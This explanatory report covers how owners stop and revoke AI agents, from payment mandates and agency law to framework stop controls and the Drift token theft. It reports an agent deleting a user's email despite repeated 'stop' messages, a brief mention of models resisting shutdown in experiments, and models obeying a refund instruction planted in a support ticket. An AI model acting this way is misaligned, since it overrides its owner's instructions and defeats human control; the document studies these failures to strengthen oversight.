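| After signing, before the agent commits | Prevents the purchase, if the agent's provider disables its key or the credential provider refuses a token | Nothing |
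| After the token is released, before the bank approves | Prevents the payment, if someone invalidates the token within seconds | Tell the merchant the order is off |
| After the bank approves, before capture | Prevents further purchases | Ask the merchant to cancel the order and release the $360 |
| After capture, before shipping | Prevents further purchases | Ask for a refund |
| After shipping | Prevents further purchases | Return the toner, perhaps at the shop's expense |

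The manager withdrew the agent's authority after the bank had approved the charge, so the toner order stands. She has five hours to call the merchant before it takes the money. Her withdrawal is still worthwhile because the open mandates do not expire until 17:00. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent might ignore this rule. Payment companies may reject the duplicate but do not have to. Without the withdrawal, the shop could pay for a second set of cartridges.

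If the merchant refuses to cancel, the manager can dispute the charge with the bank. The mandates would count against her, since they show that she approved this toner, from this merchant, for up to $400. That seems fair, because the merchant accepted the order 40 minutes before she changed her mind. But a merchant that accepted the order at 10:05, after she changed her mind, could produce the same kind of evidence. AP2's mandates and receipts have no field for the time of a withdrawal, so the shop would need its own record of when it withdrew the agent's authority and whom it told.

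#### Paying with a stablecoin

AP2 also supports payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. If the agent had paid this way, the manager would have been worse off at 10:00, because stablecoin transfers are usually final within seconds or minutes, depending on the blockchain. After that, the sender has no bank to dispute the payment with, and only the recipient can send the money back. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, but freezing them doesn't return the money to the sender, and the companies generally do it only in crime and sanctions cases.

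Before the transfer goes through, though, a stablecoin can give the owner a more reliable way to stop a payment than a mandate does. Under ERC-3009, a standard that the stablecoin USDC follows, a payer can sign a transfer for someone else to submit later. The payer can cancel it until then, and the program that keeps USDC's accounts will reject a cancelled transfer no matter who submits it, so nobody has to remember to check a list. But the owner needs access to the key that signed the transfer, and her cancellation must arrive before the merchant submits the payment. If the agent has its own wallet, it may be simpler to move the money out, or never to put much in.

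### When an agent's authority ends in law

The law on whether the shop must pay for an order placed after a withdrawal was developed for human agents. In the United States, courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law of agency. Its sections 3.06 to 3.11 cover how an agent's authority ends.

A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking the promise may make her liable for damages. The main exceptions involve authority given to protect someone else's interest, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's property. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority can also end on an agreed date, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want it to act. For instance, a human clerk who learned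 that the printer had been destroyed in a fire should stop buying toner.

All of this concerns actual authority, the permission a principal gives an agent. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal has said or done, that the agent may act for her. Under section 3.11, apparent authority does not necessarily end when actual authority does. It lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised.

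Suppose the manager dismisses a purchasing clerk at 10:00, and at 10:10 the clerk orders paper from a supplier he has dealt with for years. The shop will probably have to pay, because the supplier has no reason to think anything has changed. The shop would not have to pay if the manager had phoned the supplier at 10:05 to say the clerk had been dismissed.

A mandate could make this problem worse for owners. A merchant that receives an unexpired, correctly signed mandate has good reason to think that the agent is authorised, and AP2 gives it no way to check whether the mandate has been withdrawn. An expiry time helps the owner because a merchant that accepts an expired mandate can hardly claim to have believed it was still valid. If AP2 required merchants to check a list of withdrawn mandates, a merchant that did not check would also have a weaker claim.

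Under section 3.07, the principal's death also ends an agent's actual authority, but only once the agent has notice of it. The termination takes effect against a supplier when the supplier has notice. This protects agents and suppliers better than the older common-law rule, under which authority generally ended at the moment of death whether or not anyone knew. Similarly, under section 3.08, if a principal loses mental capacity, the agent's authority ends when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A written document, such as a durable power of attorney, can provide for the authority to continue.

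If the print shop is a company, it will survive its owner. Under a monthly mandate, however, an agent that buys for a sole trader or does somebody's household shopping could keep buying for months after that person dies, because nobody else may know it exists. Expiry is more useful than revocation in these cases, since the owner can no longer revoke the mandate.

The law is unsettled on how these rules apply to software. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. If courts keep to that view, there is no agent to notify, and an order the program places is the shop's own order. The shop could avoid it only on ordinary grounds, such as a mistake the supplier should have noticed. But if another company runs the agent as a service, a court might treat that company as the shop's legal agent, and telling the company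 to stop would then end its actual authority. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises that programs can form a contract even when no person has reviewed it, but does not specify what ends a program's authority to do so. Whichever view prevails, the manager is safer if she also tells the suppliers.

### Consumers' rights to stop payments

Consumers have some rights against their banks that do not depend on agency law. Suppose the manager has another agent at home, which buys coffee every Monday with money from her personal bank account.

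US Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, lets an owner stop a preauthorised transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. To stop a payment due on Monday, the owner would have to tell the bank by the previous Wednesday. The owner can do this by phone, but the bank may ask for written confirmation, and the stop lapses if the owner does not send it within 14 days.

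A transfer counts as preauthorised only if the consumer has authorised it in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. The weekly coffee order probably qualifies, but purchases by an agent told to buy coffee whenever the price falls below $10 probably do not, because they follow no schedule. AP2 lets a mandate specify either a regular frequency or payment "on demand", so two mandates with the same budget could give a consumer different rights.

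Regulation E also limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, typically to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss. The limit does not cover transfers by someone she gave the card or password to, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, she is liable for these transfers even when the person exceeds the authority she gave. If she lends her card to a cousin to buy milk and he buys a television, she bears the full cost.

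If giving an agent access to a bank account is like lending someone a card, the owner bears the cost of the agent's mistakes until she tells the bank to stop accepting its payments. Pressing a stop button in the agent's app might not count as telling the bank. But Regulation E's rule covers access given to "a person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. A court could decide that the owner gave access to the company providing the agent. It could also treat the agent as her own tool, in which case she made the transfers herself and they would not count as unauthorised.

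It is even less clear what happens when someone takes over the agent through prompt injection. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But an attacker who plants a message on a coffee seller's website may only influence a program that already has the consumer's password, without ever obtaining it.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use by someone with apparent authority does not count as unauthorised, so a merchant's reasonable belief in an outdated mandate could matter here too. The limit applies to business credit cards, so it could help the print shop. Regulation E would not, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

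The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), which the EU is replacing, lets payers withdraw consent to a payment until the payment becomes irrevocable. If a payer withdraws consent to a series of payments, any later payment in the series counts as unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it. A bank and a business customer can agree to exclude this right. However, member states may extend consumers' protections to businesses with fewer than ten employees and a low turnover, which could include the print shop.

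When a payment becomes irrevocable depends on how it starts. If the payer orders it from her bank, she generally cannot cancel it once the bank has received the order. She can stop a direct debit until the end of the business day before it is due. If she makes the payment through the merchant, as with most card purchases, she generally cannot cancel it after giving the merchant her consent.

It is not clear when an owner who is away gives that consent. In the toner example, it could be at 9:00, when she signs an open mandate that names two possible merchants, or at 9:20, when the agent closes it with one of them. She may lose the right to withdraw before the agent has chosen anything if she consents at 9:00, but has twenty minutes to withdraw if she consents at 9:20. If the agent then spends more than she could reasonably have expected, she may have a separate right to a refund, which the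 directive provides for some payments made through a merchant when the payer did not agree to an exact amount. She has eight weeks to claim it. Her bank could reply that she should have expected any amount below the limit she had signed.

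## The deleted inbox and tests of agents' stop controls

A bank can refuse an agent's payment, but usually nobody checks an email assistant's work before it deletes a message. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent which of her emails it would delete, and it started deleting them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people connect to their own accounts and direct through a messaging app. Yue had installed it on a Mac mini desktop computer and was messaging it from her phone.

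### Yue's inbox

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue had been trying OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well enough to gain her trust. She then gave it her real inbox. In posts that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she recalls asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and adding, "don't action until I tell you to".

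Yue thinks the agent lost this instruction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including the owner's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has looked up, which in this case was a very large inbox. When the text grows too long, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out the instruction to wait, the model no longer has it. The test inbox was small, so weeks of successful trials had not exposed the problem. Yue's screenshots show the agent's commands but not the summary, so they don't confirm her explanation.

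The commands searched for messages in batches and put them in the trash. The aim, according to a note beside one command, was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Willison describes a later command with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the program.

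Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, although the commands in the screenshots would not have deleted recent messages or those on the list. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

Yue knew of the harm within minutes and had every reason to stop it, but the control that worked was on a different machine from the one in her hand. She later called the episode a rookie mistake. Most owners of agents know much less about AI than she does and could easily make the same mistake.

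### Messages and enforced stops

"Don't action until I tell you to" and "STOP OPENCLAW" had the same weakness, since both were text for a model to read. An agent's harness works in a loop. It sends the model some text, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. A message the owner types during this loop may have to wait for the next round.

An enforced stop acts on the loop itself: the harness stops calling the model or blocks the model's proposed actions. Yue's last resort, ending the program, was an enforced stop.

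An owner can send both kinds of stop through the same chat window. Readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop" message, according to 3DTested's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If they were right, that one word might have ended the run, while her longer and more urgent messages went to the model as ordinary conversation. A separate stop button would be much safer, because an owner cannot see this difference on the screen and is unlikely to remember the exact word in an emergency.

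Software could also have enforced the instruction to ask first. Google lets users give a program permission to read their mail without permission to delete it. With that setting, OpenClaw could still have made its suggestions, but Gmail would have blocked every deletion, whatever the summary left out. Yue would then have had to delete the messages herself or grant wider access after seeing the list.

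In some experiments, models have also acted to prevent their own shutdown, which is another reason a stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the software that enforces a stop from outside the model can be faulty too.

### Approval, cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks

Developers often build a harness from a framework, a package of ready-made parts. Many frameworks include three controls. An approval gate pauses the agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. Cancellation ends a run early, and a timeout ends an action or a run that takes too long.

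Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan, an independent researcher in London, began by writing down what an owner would reasonably expect of them:

- no action that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision;
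- a rejected action never happens;
- an action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes;
- after the owner sees that a run has stopped or timed out, it has no further effects.

The frameworks' developers do not formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, the documentation and practical guides. For instance, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run pauses, not just part of it. Khan therefore calls the failures mismatches between expectation and behaviour, and leaves it to the developers to say which are bugs.

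Khan wrote the smallest program that could show each failure, with ordinary functions in place of a language model's decisions. The controls belong to the framework, so a model would only have made the results less predictable. The program logged each action that took effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, then paused, rejected, cancelled or timed out the run and checked the log. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. Tests like these can show that a failure exists, but not how often owners encounter it.

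No framework met all the expectations that applied to it.

| Failure | Where Khan found it | Where Khan did not |
|---|---|---|
| An action runs while the owner is deciding whether to approve another part of the same step | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | CrewAI has no approval gate that comes before an action |
| An action completed before the pause runs again afterwards | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
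| An action takes effect after the owner sees that the run is cancelled | All six, for at least some kinds of tool | None |
| An action takes effect after the owner sees that it has timed out | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI; CrewAI fails differently |

#### The sibling leak

Khan calls the failure in the table's first row the sibling leak and considers it the most serious. Many frameworks save time by running independent actions in parallel, as branches of a single step. An approval gate on one branch pauses that branch, but the others continue.

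Suppose a customer of the print shop asks to cancel an order of leaflets and get $900 back. The agent plans two actions in the same step, and the framework starts both at 10:00. One branch asks the manager to approve the refund and will pay it if she agrees. The other emails the customer that the refund is on its way. The first branch stops at the approval gate, and the manager's screen shows that the agent is waiting for her. The second branch has no gate, so the email goes out within a second. At 10:05 the manager rejects the refund because the shop has already printed the leaflets. The shop keeps the $900, but the customer already has an email promising the refund.

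The manager could not have prevented this by answering faster, because in Khan's tests the second branch finished before the framework could accept any decision. In one demonstration, the second branch sent a real web request, which arrived about half a second before a scripted rejection.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate, to check that the result did not come from a few contrived programs. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions behind the gate did, and neither did any of the 331 on parallel branches that were due in a later step. A developer could prevent consequential actions from running during a pause by putting them all behind a gate and never in the same step as one, although this is hard to guarantee when the model decides which actions to combine.

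#### Repeats and late effects

LangGraph and LangGraph.js resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If a step charges a customer's card and then asks a manager to approve shipping, it can charge the card again when the manager approves. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. The problem is avoidable, since the LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks save completed work and do not repeat it.

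Whether cancelling a run stops the agent's action depends on technical details that an owner would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written so that the program can interrupt it stopped cleanly. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, which the program cannot interrupt, the owner saw the run as cancelled, but the action still took effect. In LangGraph.js, even interruptible tools kept running.

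These late effects may be preventable, unlike actions already in flight, which no owner can recall. When the manager cancels, the payment may still be on her own server, where better software could stop it.

Timeouts varied most. The OpenAI framework does not attach its built-in timeout to a tool that it cannot interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had gone through, so the caller waited past the deadline.

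### How often the leak happens

The sibling leak can occur only when a model plans a sensitive action alongside another action. Khan wrote ten tasks to see how often models do this and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o produced such a plan in 14 per cent of the runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. Llama 3.3 did so in 8 per cent of the runs through one provider but almost never through another, so the provider can affect the result as well as the model.

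Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three of the tasks most likely to cause trouble. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which an action leaked, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every plan of the risky kind led to a leak. This is not very surprising, because the test program always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other, and Khan acknowledges that the earlier results had made the outcome likely. How often the models produced such a plan is more informative.

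Khan examined 431 rounds of tool use by two models, GPT-4o and Claude, on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines that Khan did not write. The models tended to look things up in parallel but act one step at a time. GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of the 52 batches that included any, and Claude never did. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that clearly required two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs. Owners who delegate such work are therefore more exposed than the averages suggest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may plan differently.

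An attacker can also cause the leak. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and tested four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o followed the instruction in the risky form in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the approval request was still pending.

There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 reports of related failures in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Five were about several approvals pending at once, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None described an action that ran while the user was deciding. Owners may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but the tests are the only direct evidence of it.

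### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed fix, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every consequential action must pass through just before it takes effect. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, and it blocks a rejected action even if the agent submits it again. It does not release the same action twice. Once the owner cancels a run, SoundGate blocks all further actions from that run, including late submissions from tools that are still working.

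In the refund example, the manager's shop would mark both the refund and the email as needing approval. The framework would still start both branches at 10:00, but the email would wait for approval. Harmless work such as looking up the order would continue.

Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, and no action leaked. The gate also held all the planted refunds. It added about a millisecond to each action and refused no legitimate action in the τ-bench tasks Khan ran with it. Khan used mathematical proofs and exhaustive searches to check a model of the gate's logic, and the checking process exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. Still, Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat them.

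The main condition is that every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool bypasses the gate without an error. Khan's answer is to have the operating system block the agent's tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. Tools that act by writing shared files need further restrictions.

A framework's developers could fix the leak internally by making all the branches wait, which would slow things down somewhat, or by building in a similar checkpoint. Switching to Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably, would not be enough. Khan found that it prevented repeated actions but still let a parallel branch run during an approval pause. This behavior is consistent with Temporal's documentation.

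SoundGate cannot recall an action after releasing it, and it cannot ensure that the owner decides well. If nobody answers a request for approval, the action waits indefinitely unless the owner has set a deadline after which the gate rejects it. With a gate on every deletion in an inbox like Yue's, she would have received a very long series of requests and might have started approving them without reading them.

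### How often owners interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed published figures on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and other agents that customers run on Anthropic's Claude models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

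Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

Anthropic infers that people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But people who found the agent hard to control may have given it up before they became experienced users, which would affect the comparison.

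Most interruptions were probably not emergencies. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The study does not measure how many interruptions prevented harm, whether they came in time, or how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

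An owner also has to be present to interrupt an agent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, though that figure has since fallen somewhat. Among customers' own agents, people took some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

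Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the model's judgement, so an owner cannot rely on them, just as Yue could not rely on the agent to ask before deleting her email.

When the agent does ask for permission, users nearly always give it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate for Claude Code's requests at 93 per cent, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), citing Anthropic's data, puts it at 97 per cent for single commands. Either figure could mean that almost all the requests were reasonable or that users had stopped reading them. Telling which would require knowing how many of the approved actions were mistakes.

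The study covers one company's models, and one of those models classified the data. Claude Code's users are mostly writing software. They tend to be at a keyboard while the agent works, and they can often restore an earlier version of a file. The print shop's manager leaves her agent to buy paper while she serves customers. She may interrupt it far less often, and returning a delivered pallet of paper is harder than reversing a change to code.

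### Documented stop options

Some owners may have no stop control. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues searched the public documentation of 30 agents for a way to pause or stop them and found one for 20. They found none for four others that could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. After giving an instruction to Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet, both browser agents, users could not easily intervene before the task ended.

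The figures describe what companies had published by 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test the controls, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. The survey may therefore have missed stop controls that companies had not documented, and counted some that do not work as owners expect. OpenClaw was not among the 30 agents. A survey of this kind could have counted the stop word in its code as a stop mechanism, if it was documented, but Yue still had to run to her computer to stop the agent.

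On some business platforms, the only stop control halts every agent at once or withdraws the whole deployment. If the print shop used such a platform for both purchasing and customer emails, the manager could not stop a mistaken paper order without also stopping replies to customers. She might well look into the problem before stopping the agents, as Knight's staff did.

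## The Salesloft Drift breach and the withdrawal of stolen credentials

When someone steals an agent's credentials, the owner may see nothing unusual, unlike Summer Yue, who could see her agent deleting her email. The agent keeps working while the thief uses its access from another computer. In August 2025 this happened to hundreds of companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors to their websites.

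Drift belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Drift's customers owned their chat agents, and many had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service where companies keep records of their own customers. For each connection, Drift held a token that gave it access to the customer's Salesforce account.

### Twelve days with stolen tokens

Google's threat researchers published an early account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They reported that an intruder had used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, and had then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

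The intruder took the tokens from Drift's cloud hosting account, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices. Shutting down the chat agent on a customer's website would not have stopped the intruder, who did not need it to be running.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers", and by early September The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. These figures measure different things, because a company can be exposed without losing data and can lose data without announcing it.

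The companies also differ on who noticed the problem. Salesloft said in an alert that it had detected a security issue in Drift. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* dates the alert to 20 August. Salesforce wrote that its own security teams had detected unusual activity. Neither company credits a customer with the discovery.

| Credential | Known misuse | Who had to withdraw it | When |
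|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for Salesforce | 8 to 18 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August |
| Tokens for Google email | 9 August | Google | 28 August |
| Keys customers had set up themselves for other services | Not known | Each customer | When the customer acted |
| Passwords and keys in the copied data | Not known | Each customer | When the customer found them |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens twelve days after the first known misuse and two days after the last. This prevented the thief from using those tokens again, but the thief may already have finished copying data.

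In its first notice, Salesloft told customers without a Salesforce connection that the problem did not affect them. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself. Salesloft asked customers who had connected Drift to another service with their own key to revoke the key at that service.

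The first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would give Drift new tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the breach, later reported that the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September. None of the companies reported misuse of the new tokens, but a customer who reconnected immediately may have put a new token on a system the intruder could still enter.

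The customers had the right and good reason to withdraw Drift's access, and an administrator could do so by disconnecting it in the settings. Workday, a business software company, learned of the problem on 23 August, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes a similar response as soon as that company learned of the breach. Customers did not know they needed to act until the known misuse of their Salesforce accounts was over. Lack of expertise was probably not the main problem, since Palo Alto Networks itself sells security products.

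Genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, so a customer could have looked for signs of theft by checking for Drift tokens used from any other address. Salesloft recommended this check after the breach. It would be safer for the service to refuse tokens from other addresses, since the block works even if nobody is watching. The block would not stop a thief who sent requests through Drift's own servers.

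### Who else withdrew access

Salesforce could act without each customer's permission. On 28 August it disabled Drift's connection for everyone, and later that day it cut off all of Salesloft's other products. Salesloft had no evidence of misuse in those products, and Salesforce described the step as a precaution. Salesforce restored them on 7 September but left Drift disabled.

For those ten days, customers' sales records did not synchronise, and customers could not use Salesloft's forecasting tools. Other Salesloft AI agents kept working with data they had already copied from Salesforce. This was harmless here, but it shows that a disconnected agent can still use data it has already read.

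Salesforce's action was blunt, but leaving the decision to the owners would have meant waiting for hundreds of administrators to hear the news and respond. According to its *Security Advisory* (2026), Salesforce used the same power again in June 2026 to disable the connection to another company's app, Klue Battlecards, after a security incident.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Drift's connections used OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password. A typical connection works like this:

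1. The customer's administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift's access.
2. Salesforce gives Drift an access token, which opens the account for a limited time, and a refresh token, which can obtain more access tokens.
3. Drift sends the access token with each request.
4. When the access token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get another, without anyone logging in again.

The refresh token is used to get new access tokens, so the administrator doesn't have to log in every hour or so. It is more valuable to a thief than an access token because it can keep the access going for months. If the owner revokes only the access token, the thief can use the refresh token to get another. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds.

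The owner of a token, or the program holding it, revokes it by telling the authorisation server, which issued it, that it is no longer valid. The OAuth revocation standard, published in 2013, requires servers that follow it to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A revoked access token may continue to work for a time, depending on how the service receiving it checks tokens.

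Some services check a token with the authorisation server whenever they receive one. Others check it locally, accepting it if the issuer's digital signature is genuine and the token has not expired. A local check is faster and works even when the authorisation server is down, but it does not detect that a token has been revoked.

Suppose the print shop's agent receives a one-hour access token at 9:00 and a thief copies it, along with the refresh token. At 9:10 the manager revokes both, so the thief can no longer get new access tokens. A service that checks tokens with the authorisation server rejects the stolen access token from 9:10, but one that checks them locally accepts it until it expires at 10:00.

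With five-minute tokens, the thief would have had at most five minutes left instead of fifty. But the agent would have to fetch a new token twelve times as often, and an outage at the authorisation server would stop the agent within minutes. A thief with a working refresh token can also keep getting new access tokens, so short lifetimes limit the damage only after the owner has revoked that token. An expiring payment mandate ends without any action from the owner.

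#### Okta's manual kill switch

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes these gaps on the support page for its AI agent kill switch. To use the switch, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server associated with it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

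That last step would be easy to miss in an emergency, because the term "kill switch" suggests that using it stops the agent completely. Disabling the authorisation server could also affect any other agents that get their tokens from it.

The switch does not trigger automatically, even if the agent breaks a policy or behaves strangely. Okta advises customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written plan, and it lists automatic triggers as a planned feature. A switch like this could not have helped Drift's customers until someone told them about the theft.

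#### Credentials passed to other agents

If an agent gives another agent a copy of its token, revoking the token cuts off both. The agent may instead obtain a new token for the other agent, perhaps with narrower permissions. Revoking the original may then leave the new token working unless the issuer recorded that it came from the original. If the print shop's agent had obtained a separate token for a delivery agent, the manager might not know it existed.

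Zhou and Zhang's survey describes designs that avoid this by never giving the agent a reusable credential. In one design, a separate program called a custodian keeps the credential, checks that the owner has approved the specific operation and then carries it out. They note that this depends on every request going through the custodian. The manager could then withdraw access in one place. But a custodian that serves many owners is an attractive target. Drift held tokens for hundreds of companies, and an intruder needed to break into only one company's systems to take them.

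### A queued order that outlives its credential

Even if the manager revokes every token, some of the agent's work may still go ahead. Zhu and Wang's example of this, moved to the print shop, could go as follows:

- At 10:00 the agent reserves 40 boxes of paper. The supplier checks its token and accepts. The agent also leaves a message in a queue, telling a separate ordering service to confirm the reservation at 10:30.
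- At 10:10 the manager cancels the task and receives confirmation.
- At 10:11 she revokes the agent's token.
- At 10:12 she sees that the agent's process has ended.
- At 10:30 the ordering service reads the message and confirms the reservation. The supplier checked the token at 10:00 and does not check it again, so the order goes through.

All three things the manager checked were true, but none affected the queued message. Better confirmation messages would not solve the problem. Zhu and Wang point out that two common standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting agents to one another, treat cancellation as a request. The recipient tries to stop but does not guarantee that every effect has ended.

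#### Retiring the authority behind the work

Zhu and Wang propose numbering each period of an owner's authority and retiring that number when the owner wants to stop the agent. For example, all of the agent's current work might carry the number 7.

1. A central record retires number 7, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that could carry out the work sets up a barrier, or "fence", and refuses anything numbered 7 from then on.
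3. Each service reports what it had already accepted under number 7. It also accounts for every message it sent to or received from another service.
4. A separate program checks the reports and decides whether the old authority is finished, is still active or cannot be accounted for.

At 10:30 the supplier's fence would reject the confirmation because it carries number 7. If the confirmation had arrived after the central record retired number 7 but before the supplier set up its fence, the order would have gone through. The supplier would then have had to report the order so the manager would know to ask for a cancellation.

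The services have to account for messages because two of them can each correctly report that they have nothing pending while a message is travelling between them. If the supplier never replies, the result remains uncertain, however long the wait.

#### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested a program based on this design in 17 cases, using harmless records instead of real orders. Part of the test compared a cancellation alone with a fence. The fence also blocked the late action in one case where they restarted the system after setting up the fence, and in another where a second program had loaded the old records before the stop. In two more cases, a service could not supply the necessary evidence, and the program correctly did not report the work as stopped.

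All 17 cases gave the results Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, and a separately written checking program confirmed them. It also rejected 44 records that they had falsified. This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but they chose the cases themselves. They did not separately test revoking a token or ending a process, and for those they rely on argument and on examples like the paper order.

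The design requires someone to list every service and route through which the agent could act, and every service must be able to block the retired authority. If a service offers no way to block it or to check what is pending, the owner may never get a definite answer. The design also does not undo anything a service accepted before it began blocking that authority.

Few paper merchants are likely to install a fence for a shop with six employees, so the manager would usually get an uncertain result. This would still be more useful than a bare confirmation of her cancellation, because she would know which supplier to phone.

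### Agents that work for several owners

Finding everything that depends on a credential is hard, so an owner might prefer to revoke the authority of every agent further down the chain. Doing so can stop work that someone else has authorised.

Suppose the print shop and a bakery each have a purchasing agent. Both use the same price-comparison agent, which uses a courier agent to arrange deliveries. The print shop's manager withdraws her purchasing agent's permission to use the comparison agent. If the system then cuts off the comparison agent and every agent below it, the bakery's flour order stops too.

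Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for working out which agents should lose their authority altogether:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the network of delegations and e is the delegation being withdrawn. The function "reach" gives the agents that have an unbroken chain of authority from some owner, and the backslash means "leave out". The system lists these agents before and after the withdrawal and revokes any that appear only on the first list.

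In the example, the comparison and courier agents are on both lists because the bakery still authorises them, so the rule leaves them running and ends only the print shop's permission. If the bakery had never used them, they would drop off the second list and lose their authority.

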